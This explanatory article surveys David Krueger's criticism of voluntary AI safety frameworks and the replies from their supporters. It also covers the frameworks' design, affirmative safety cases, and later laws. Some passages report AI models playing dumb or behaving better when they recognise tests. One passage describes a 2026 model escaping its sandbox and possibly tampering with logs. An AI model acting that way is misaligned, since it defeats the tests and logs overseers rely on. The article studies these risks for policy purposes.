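# David Krueger's criticism of responsible scaling policies and voluntary AI safety frameworks

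## The company safety frameworks and David Krueger

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely and when it would hold back. Anthropic, which makes Claude, issued the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and other large developers have since written their own. These are voluntary safety frameworks, meaning that each company writes, applies and can change its own rules. Governments set and enforce binding regulation, which a company cannot drop on its own.

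David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, argues that companies' voluntary safety promises cannot replace law and help make building more powerful models look acceptable. Company staff and other supporters reply that the frameworks restrain developers now and give lawmakers a basis for later rules. The two sides disagree about whether the promises bind anyone and whether they bring law closer or delay it. Much of that argument depends on what the companies wrote in 2023.

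### How a responsible scaling policy works

The design came largely from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, posted the week after Anthropic's policy took effect, describes the general approach. A company names a dangerous ability and picks a capability threshold, a level of that ability that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. It then tests its models as they grow. Work continues while a model stays under the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must have the matching safeguards in place or stop until it does. An RSP is mostly a set of if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going on."

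METR illustrated this with bioweapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without restrictions. If the developer could not control users, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with such abilities until its security was adequate. METR thought some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require a company to commit to an indefinite pause.

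METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium (a halt that applies to every developer) and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups would not have to settle their disagreement first, because the decision to stop would depend on test results. METR attached a large condition to this: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It also expected that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

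### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's (2023) policy, which took effect on September 19, covered only catastrophic risks. The company defined these as harm caused directly by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a system loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.

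Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, along with probably everyone else's. A model at this level shows early signs of dangerous ability but is of little practical use to an attacker. For instance, it might produce bioweapons information that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to matter. The safeguards were mostly things Anthropic was already doing or had promised the White House that July: publishing a description of each major model, enforcing a usage policy, training models to refuse harmful requests, and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves.

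A model reached ASL-3 if access to it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks. It counted any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model's trained refusals did not lower its level, because anyone with the weights could remove them for less than that.

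The policy set different conditions for training an ASL-3 model and for using one. Before training past the ASL-3 warning signs, Anthropic had to have:

- security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even states could not do so without significant expense;
- limits on which staff could see its training techniques;
- a definition of ASL-4, with tests for its warning signs.

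Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, world-class experts had to try, and fail, to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. The company also had to run automated misuse detection and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It called this approach "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each level before training models at the level below.

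Anthropic was due to test its models every three months, and also whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique, grew fourfold. It aimed to set its warning tests to go off about a factor of six in effective compute before the real danger point. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning at one test can have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which still leaves it short of the danger point, though only by a factor of 1.5. But this assumes that the tests reveal what a model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

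If a test did go off and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue. If it was not ready, training would pause while staff studied the model, and what came next depended on what they found:

- If the test had been too cautious, they would write new tests, amend the policy accordingly, and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
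- If the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Under a separate rule, if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency.

These promises are concrete, and the commitment to pause is explicit. But one way Anthropic could end a pause was to decide that its own test had been too strict and then amend the policy, so the amendment rule matters a lot.

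The board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that Anthropic created to help choose its board. Nobody outside the company's governing structure had a vote. Anthropic also had to record each change in the public document before acting on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, reported to the board and the Trust every quarter on how well the company was following the policy. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental but allowed for a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case it would consult governments and make its reasons public as far as possible.

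### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on December 18. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories, whereas Anthropic gave each model a single level. The categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

In cybersecurity, a model rated medium might more than double the speed of a skilled attacker on key tasks. A model rated high could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help. A model rated critical could do the same for flaws of every severity in all kinds of software, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In persuasion, a category with no counterpart in Anthropic's policy, a critical rating meant that a model could produce content strong enough to convince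 almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if every such score was high or lower. A high score before safeguards also called for tighter security around the model's weights. OpenAI planned to test models at least once per doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase.

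At OpenAI, a Preparedness team did the testing and wrote monthly reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, weighed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and could do so without the advisory group. The board could reverse a decision afterwards. Amendments to the framework followed the same process, so OpenAI's management could change the rules unless the board stepped in, while Anthropic's management needed its board to agree first. OpenAI did provide for independent auditors to check its scores, on a schedule set by the advisory group or when the leadership or board asked.

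The two documents were otherwise similar. Both dealt only with catastrophe, set separate conditions for building and releasing a model, and left the company to judge its own results. The bigger difference in substance was in the safeguards. Anthropic listed many of them in advance. OpenAI mostly set a target score and left open how to reach it, which is more flexible but harder for an outsider to check.

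*Scaling AI Safely*, a policy paper the Federation of American Scientists wrote for a US standards agency, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and found the thresholds in both too vague. Anthropic's ASL-3 depended on a "substantial" increase in risk, and OpenAI's high rating for biological and similar threats depended on "meaningfully improved assistance". Reasonable people could disagree about whether either threshold had been met, and a company with a costly safeguard to build has a reason to prefer the looser reading. The Federation also disliked the term "responsible scaling policy" because it presupposes that scaling will continue. Krueger's objection to the frameworks begins with much the same concern.

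### From Seoul to the current versions

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

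The two 2023 texts are no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, after a February rewrite that dropped the company's promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025, and tracks three categories. It no longer includes persuasion or distinguishes between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

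OpenAI announced another revision of its framework in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would extend the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. The existing framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the critical level in cybersecurity.

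### David Krueger

Krueger's background is in technical research. As an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, Krueger led an AI safety group that studied, among other problems, systems that learn their training tasks well but then pursue the wrong goal in new surroundings. In 2024, Krueger moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, the city's AI research institute.

In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, the UK government announced that Krueger would work with its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce was planning its research before the AI summit that November, and the government was asking AI companies to set out their policies on "responsible capability scaling" for the summit.

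Krueger is better known for the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which he claims in a forum profile to have initiated. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the executives who signed ran companies that later published the frameworks Krueger criticises.

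In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public and "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence", a much more ambitious goal than better company policies. The name is a response to the claim that such AI is inevitable. Krueger hopes that in ten years people will look back on the race roughly as they now look back on slavery.

Krueger's criticism of the frameworks is scattered across posts on X, comments on the forum LessWrong, co-written papers, interviews and, since September 2025, a newsletter called "The Real AI". There is little record of it from 2023, when the frameworks first appeared. Krueger published six posts on LessWrong that year, none with a title about scaling policies. The evidence of Krueger's views at the time is mostly short remarks, in which Krueger tends to give a verdict without much of the reasoning.

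The January 2023 post "Why I hate the 'accident vs. misuse' AI x-risk dichotomy" comes closest. It concerns "structural risk", danger that comes more from competition and institutions than from one faulty system or bad actor. Eight months later, Anthropic built its policy around misuse and autonomous models. It called "broader societal processes" important but explicitly left them out of the policy's scope. Reading the post as criticism of that later policy would be a stretch, but it shows that Krueger already cared about risks that testing one model at a time would miss.

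Most of the longer texts have several authors. Krueger was one of two dozen signatories of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which urged companies to make if-then commitments while regulation was still being prepared. In 2024 Krueger co-wrote papers on affirmative safety, the principle that a developer must show that risk is below a set limit, and on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Joint papers are compromises, so they are weaker evidence of Krueger's own position than the newsletter or the comments. In one comment, Krueger disputes whether the public ever understood Anthropic's policy as a promise that the company could withdraw simply by announcing a change of mind.

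## Krueger's case that company promises cannot replace law

An if-then commitment works only if somebody notices when its condition has been met. Krueger's clearest remarks on the frameworks from 2023 are about this step, and he made them in an argument with someone who had worked on Anthropic's policy.

### Doubts about the tests

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, distinguished between capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and safety evaluations, which measure whether it would try. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, conceded that nobody yet knew how to run a reliable safety evaluation. But he thought developers could rely mainly on capability evaluations while models were still fairly weak. He argued that they could make these evaluations reliable with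 careful engineering and fine-tuning, here meaning extra training to bring out what a model can do.

In a comment on November 22, Krueger strongly disagreed with both this claim and the post's title, and called the thinking behind such claims "dangerously narrow". He argued that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that nobody can predict when the next one will arrive. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model also gains abilities from whatever people connect it to, such as software tools and, in time, whole organisations. A developer can retrain its own model or examine its internals, which most outsiders cannot do, but Krueger doubted that this advantage would be enough against the ingenuity of everyone else in the world.

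Hubinger replied within hours that the original statement was probably too strong, but that the problem was "not that bad". He said that chain of thought did little for most tasks, and that developers could test directly for the skills that make such techniques work, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors. They could also keep their largest models in-house, or share them only with partners whose software they had checked.

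Later developments have undercut the remark about chain of thought. Since late 2024 the leading companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, with large gains in mathematics and programming. This only partly vindicates Krueger, because much of the gain came from new training, and a company following its own policy would test a model again after such training. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed for abilities that cheap further training could bring out. But a company can allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet only by leaving a safety margin, which may prove too small.

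By 2026 Krueger was more worried that models would cheat. Krueger told Vennavally-Rao in *'State of emergency'* (2026), a Canadian television news report, that an AI system "can play nice, it can play dumb", and that smarter systems would be better at it. Krueger also told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment was likely to change this in the foreseeable future. Krueger saw government testing firsthand during six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, and left in early 2024. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, by Mattila, quotes Krueger's later description of many of the methods as "silly" and "BS".

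On this view, a test that finds a dangerous ability is still useful. Krueger objects to treating a test that finds none as permission to continue, as RSPs do.

### Self-assessment and competition

Even if the tests worked, the companies would still decide for themselves what the results meant. The most detailed criticism of this arrangement came from Siméon Campos, an ally of Krueger's. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), posted under the name simeon_c, he compared the frameworks with the way other dangerous industries operate. A nuclear regulator starts by setting how likely an accident is allowed to be, whereas Anthropic and METR started with abilities that a model might have and never said how much risk they would accept.

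Campos cited METR's suggestion that a bioweapons threshold be set at the point where most people with a life sciences degree could, with a model's help, match a specialist with a PhD. Without a stated limit on the risk itself, nobody can say why the threshold should be most of them, or whether it would be acceptable if only 10% could. Anthropic had similarly written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and that if such a model did survive, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was bad management or bad luck.

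Campos wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to find out what the policy allowed in practice. The panel would publish its methods and its estimates, including the yearly chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model. Campos had informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several put it above 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. An unpublished poll of acquaintances is poor evidence for any particular figure, but it shows that people who accepted the same description of a model could disagree about whether building it was tolerable. Anthropic's policy contained no number that would settle the disagreement.

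Campos argued that estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster is useful even if the numbers are guesswork. Campos gave the example of nuclear engineers in the 1970s, who had few accidents to learn from but became more careful by making estimates anyway.

A company that judges itself is also competing with others. If it stops, it puts only itself at a disadvantage, while its rivals catch up and the danger from their models remains. In a forum comment about the social causes of AI risk, Krueger wrote that people in AI safety had been "overly optimistic about companies prioritizing safety over competitiveness", and called this one of their predictable mistakes.

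Anthony Aguirre applied the point to RSPs in a comment on Hubinger's post. He belongs to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Aguirre argued that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same pressure twice, first not to pause at all and then to end the pause quickly.

Campos found this pressure written into the policies as a "white knight clause", an exception that lets a careful company race ahead because its rivals are worse. Anthropic's version covered only extreme emergencies, and Campos acknowledged that it was weaker than METR's. But every developer thinks it is one of the good companies, so any of them could claim the exception.

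A company could hire outside judges and publish its risk estimates without any new law, but it cannot make its competitors stop when it stops. This is probably the best argument for law rather than better promises. A national law can make competitors stop, but only within that country, which is why Krueger wants international limits.

### The name

Most criticism of the term "responsible scaling" comes from people other than Krueger. He rejected the claim in Hubinger's title that RSPs are "pauses done right", but *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt (2023), discusses the language more fully. Like the Federation of American Scientists, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the term presupposes scaling. He also objected that it implies a company can scale responsibly, and preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments". Ryan Greenblatt,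 an AI safety researcher, agreed that the name implied false things but doubted that this mattered much.

Campos thought it mattered because policymakers would struggle to tell a strict policy from a weak one, and would tend to accept the weak one if it came with the message that safety and rapid progress do not conflict. Campos proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a notice at the top saying that the companies could not show that the measures were sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as policy.

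Another commenter on Hubinger's post quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised the policy for slowing a company down only where there was a critical danger. Supporters see this as the whole appeal of the policy, while people who think companies should already have stopped take it as confirmation that the policy exists to keep them going.

The objection to the wording applies mainly to Anthropic. OpenAI avoided the term, and Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The critics' larger claim, that the policies reassure lawmakers who should be alarmed, was a prediction when they made it in autumn 2023.

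### Affirmative safety

Under an RSP, a developer carries on until a test shows danger. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Krueger and Campos, proposed reversing this. Regulators would name the risks that matter and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below every limit before going ahead.

Their limits, offered only as illustrations, were 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They did not say what period each limit covers, although the period makes a large difference. By contrast, the nuclear standard they cited requires a reactor's design to keep the expected frequency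 of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

A developer could draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for instance, a novice helps to train a model on a task and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to give answers that look right to a novice.
- **Cognitive evidence** comes from inside the model. Testers might give a developer 100 models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and ask the developer to pick those out by examining their internals.
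- **Developmental evidence** comes from how the developer built the model, ideally with mathematical guarantees about what it can do.
- **Operational evidence** concerns the company itself, including its security, its safety culture and its readiness for an emergency.

Much of this did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues wrote that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen such a case, and that they knew of few formal guarantees for leading models.

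Krueger and his co-authors gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks some credit. They cited two policies as examples of the operational evidence they wanted: Anthropic's promise not to develop ASL-3 models without strong enough security, and OpenAI's rule that staff could quickly alert leadership to a sudden severe risk. In each case they wanted the state to go further, with officials checking security at every company and receiving the emergency warnings too. Their whole proposal depends on a regulator with the power to refuse permission. They stated outright that voluntary rules are no substitute for binding regulation. That statement was about the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, but by implication it applies to company policies too.

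*Safety Cases* (2024), which Krueger wrote with Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and Thomas Larsen, sorts the arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would contain it, or that it can cause harm but will not. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

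A developer that relied on behavioural tests alone would need roughly 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model stays below a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 tasks. This rough calculation comes from neither paper. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 299,600. Software can run that many simple prompts, but human experts who spend dozens of hours on each subject cannot complete that many trials.

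Even a perfect run would only put an upper bound on the failure rate per task, whereas the proposed limit is on the chance of a catastrophe. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 still means ten failures daily. Whether any of them matters depends on who is asking and what else that person would need to do harm.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, 300,000 clean trials show only how it acts under test, and so would another million. Wasil and colleagues cited an Anthropic employee's account of testing Claude 3 Opus as evidence that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. They therefore emphasised evidence from inside the model, which developers were least able to supply.

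### Promises as a stopgap

A month before the exchange with Hubinger, Krueger signed a paper led by Bengio and Hinton asking companies to make if-then commitments, the kind of promise RSPs contain, as a stopgap until regulation was ready. *Science* published it in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The signatories wanted the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. They also wanted governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared.

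This is consistent with the claim that promises cannot replace law. METR itself described RSPs as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own. It is harder to reconcile with the charge that the promises do harm by making scaling look acceptable, or with Krueger's comment that November, since an if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test for whether its condition has been met.

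Krueger may have thought that a detailed policy under outside scrutiny would be worth having for a while, and that the actual policies fell short of this, or the paper may have been a compromise. Either way, his signature is evidence that his criticism was not a rejection of all company commitments.

### From regulation to a moratorium

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. Krueger publicly asked whether the model's weights had left OpenAI's servers. When others replied that this was improbable, Krueger wrote that OpenAI needed to rule it out "to a very high confidence level" and had the burden of proving it. If a copy were outside those servers, pausing development at OpenAI would no longer stop it.

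Krueger did not take OpenAI's word because the company had not known about the escape for days and was relying heavily on AI to investigate it. Krueger also gathered from a talk at the Black Hat security conference that the model had gained full control of the machine it was running on, raising the question of whether it could have tampered with the logs. Krueger admitted to knowing little about computer security and offered no evidence that the weights had leaked. Krueger's demand applies affirmative safety to a single incident, but there was no agreed standard of proof, and no one outside OpenAI had the authority to decide when the company had met the demand.

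On September 12, Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can build better versions of themselves would be the hardest.

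Krueger told Vennavally-Rao that calls to slow down were very welcome but that these plans did not go far enough, fast enough. He said the world needed "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Krueger thinks it more likely than not that, without a change of course, rogue AI will permanently disempower humanity within five years. Someone who believes this will see little use in going somewhat more slowly. Amodei also takes the risk seriously, and in 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%, but that estimate makes it easier to justify a plan that reduces the danger while development continues.

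Krueger's move from regulation to a moratorium is smaller than it looks. In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt said that convincing affirmative safety cases based on understanding a model's internals were quite unlikely within five years, and that requiring them would therefore be close to a ban. If Krueger is right that no foreseeable investment will produce tests that can show a system is safe, a regulator who strictly applied the 2024 proposal would have to refuse every application to build a superintelligent system.

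Krueger also argues that a ban would be easier to get. In the essay *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger writes that people can understand and trust a simple halt, whereas a mistake in detailed regulation could let a dangerous system through or give some authority too much power. Many people also dislike the prospect of mass unemployment and human obsolescence, even if companies keep control of their systems. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments could enforce a halt by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, since only a few suppliers exist.

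A halt is simpler to describe, but enforcing one would still mean deciding which chips and models count, inspecting facilities in rival countries, and giving somebody the power to do it. People who distrust regulators with such power might not trust the enforcers of a halt either.

The companies have responded to doubts about their testing by agreeing to give outsiders access. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

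This answers much of the complaint that companies judge themselves. People who work inside the building can check whether staff ran the tests they reported, and they may hear about an escaped model long before the public does. If they can also study training records and model internals, they have a better chance of catching a model that behaves well only in tests, although their methods for this are no more reliable than those of the company's own researchers. But they cannot order a halt, and they do not decide how much risk is acceptable. Each company voluntarily committed to giving them access, and they have no say over a competitor that does not let them in.

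## The case for the frameworks, and whether they lead to law

Supporters of the frameworks hope that lawmakers will require what companies now do by choice. Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky made this case in autumn 2023. All three had ties to Anthropic and thought regulation was necessary.

### Pauses with conditions

Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, addressed people campaigning for a pause. He argued that they presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. A call to "pause" is vague, while an RSP gives a developer particular tests to run and a point at which to stop. Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted AI development to stop altogether, but thought this unrealistic for now. He expected that a full stop, if it ever came, would come through RSPs with thresholds that were practically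 impossible to meet.

In his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain capability levels. Once this system was in place, governments would make it compulsory. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to examine a model's internals well enough to tell whether it was deceiving them, and governments would require that check for any model that might be able to take over. A company whose model failed the check could not scale further until it solved the problem.

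Hubinger's reasons for starting with companies were political. He argued that a company gives up little by promising to restrict models it has not built yet, and that governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry has accepted a standard.

The plan needed governments to act, and commenters on the post later pointed out that governments mostly had not. At the start of 2025, one wrote that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs imposed by international regulation might be. Another thought the post had blurred voluntary and compulsory RSPs, and that the world had mostly got voluntary ones, except perhaps in Europe.

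### The tenfold claim

Christiano led the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

He thought that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk of catastrophe from AI about tenfold. He expected strong signs of danger to appear before anything irreversible happened, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to control the danger or to stop. He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and follow them.

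A commenter on the Alignment Forum called the figure "wild", arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and that if it is very hard, a pause of a few years will not help much. Christiano replied that a good policy would pause development for longer in that case, and that a world willing to halt a huge industry might put a thousand times more effort into safety than a careless one. The commenter partly conceded but still estimated that risk would fall by a factor of only about 1.25. From a starting risk of 50%, Christiano's guess would leave 5% and the commenter's guess would leave 40%.

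Christiano also explained in that exchange that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", so the tenfold figure is not an estimate of what companies can achieve with their own policies. He wrote that even a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk, and that people could therefore reasonably object to calling it "responsible" when private companies impose a 1% risk of extinction.

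### A compromise

Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had helped METR frame RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built such systems soon and on the current course. Ideally, he wanted the whole world to pause and to stop making more of the most useful chips. But he worried about a partial version. If governments restricted large training runs but left chips and algorithms alone, progress could jump when the pause ended. If only some countries had rules, researchers could move elsewhere.

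Like METR, he saw RSPs as a compromise between people who disagreed about the danger. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to accept that at least some result would justify a pause, because they could argue about the exact conditions later.

### Where the two sides agree

Christiano and Karnofsky both said that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. Christiano thought that a competent enough government would already be regulating AI. He also thought that a durable, global and well-enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs, but that it would have serious drawbacks and was unlikely to happen. Krueger could agree with most of these views.

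METR took the same position, partly because critics pushed it to. The introduction to ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, apparently an earlier version of the same page, called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe and did not warn that they would be insufficient. METR revised the passage on October 26, 2023, a month after publication. It explained in a footnote that readers had worried it would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable.

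Hubinger answered Krueger directly, but their exchange was about whether tests can find dangerous abilities, not about law. In their 2023 posts, Christiano and Karnofsky answered the general objection that RSPs would get in the way of regulation. Several other people were making that objection at the time, and the posts did not mention Krueger.

Akash Wasil, who later wrote *Affirmative safety* with Krueger and others, made that objection in a 2023 essay for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. He argued that RSPs formalized the companies' belief that they should be free to keep racing as long as they ran tests, and that some evidence suggested the companies were actively opposing meaningful regulation.

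### A template or a substitute

The main disagreement is about how lawmakers respond when companies have already made promises. Christiano expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers existing practices to copy and making serious precautions look normal. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought RSPs made regulation harder. METR added that regulators could hire people who had already run such a system.

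Critics expected the promises to reduce the pressure for law, partly by making continued scaling look acceptable. One critic, replying to Karnofsky, wrote that the British government wanted something substantial to show its voters before its AI summit, and that it might accept a weak solution if companies offered one, using up a rare moment of political attention. Hubinger, by contrast, thought that people gain influence by winning small victories, so a weak policy now makes a stronger one more likely.

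Aviation is an encouraging precedent for supporters of the frameworks. In the early 1920s the United States had no federal rules for civil flying. Much of the industry wanted them because crashes frightened away customers and investors. In 1926 Congress put the government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Industry committees still write detailed standards that regulators accept, including those for flight software.

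But a new airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. Krueger and his co-authors wanted regulators to have that kind of power to refuse AI systems, which a company framework does not give them. Aviation regulators could also learn from crashes that killed a limited number of people, while the frameworks are meant to prevent disasters that might be much larger.

### What lawmakers did

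Lawmakers have borrowed heavily from the frameworks, but American law still gives no official the job of approving a model before its release.

| Measure | Main demands on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
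| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment and mitigation, with a framework sent to the regulator | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, auditors, board oversight | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

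SB 1047 came closest to turning an RSP into law. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and be able to shut the model down. Anthropic at first asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to remove the state's power to enforce precautions before any harm had occurred. The company preferred to hold developers liable after a catastrophe, taking into account the quality of their safety plans. After Wiener amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

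OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". Krueger's allies make much the same complaint about the frameworks.

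After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 followed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety measures while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

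SB 53 makes a company's promises binding while they remain in its framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic supported SB 53 and then published a separate document to comply with it, so its RSP remained voluntary.

Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say more should follow. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also report that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. METR's prediction about staff has partly come true. One contributor to the report now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

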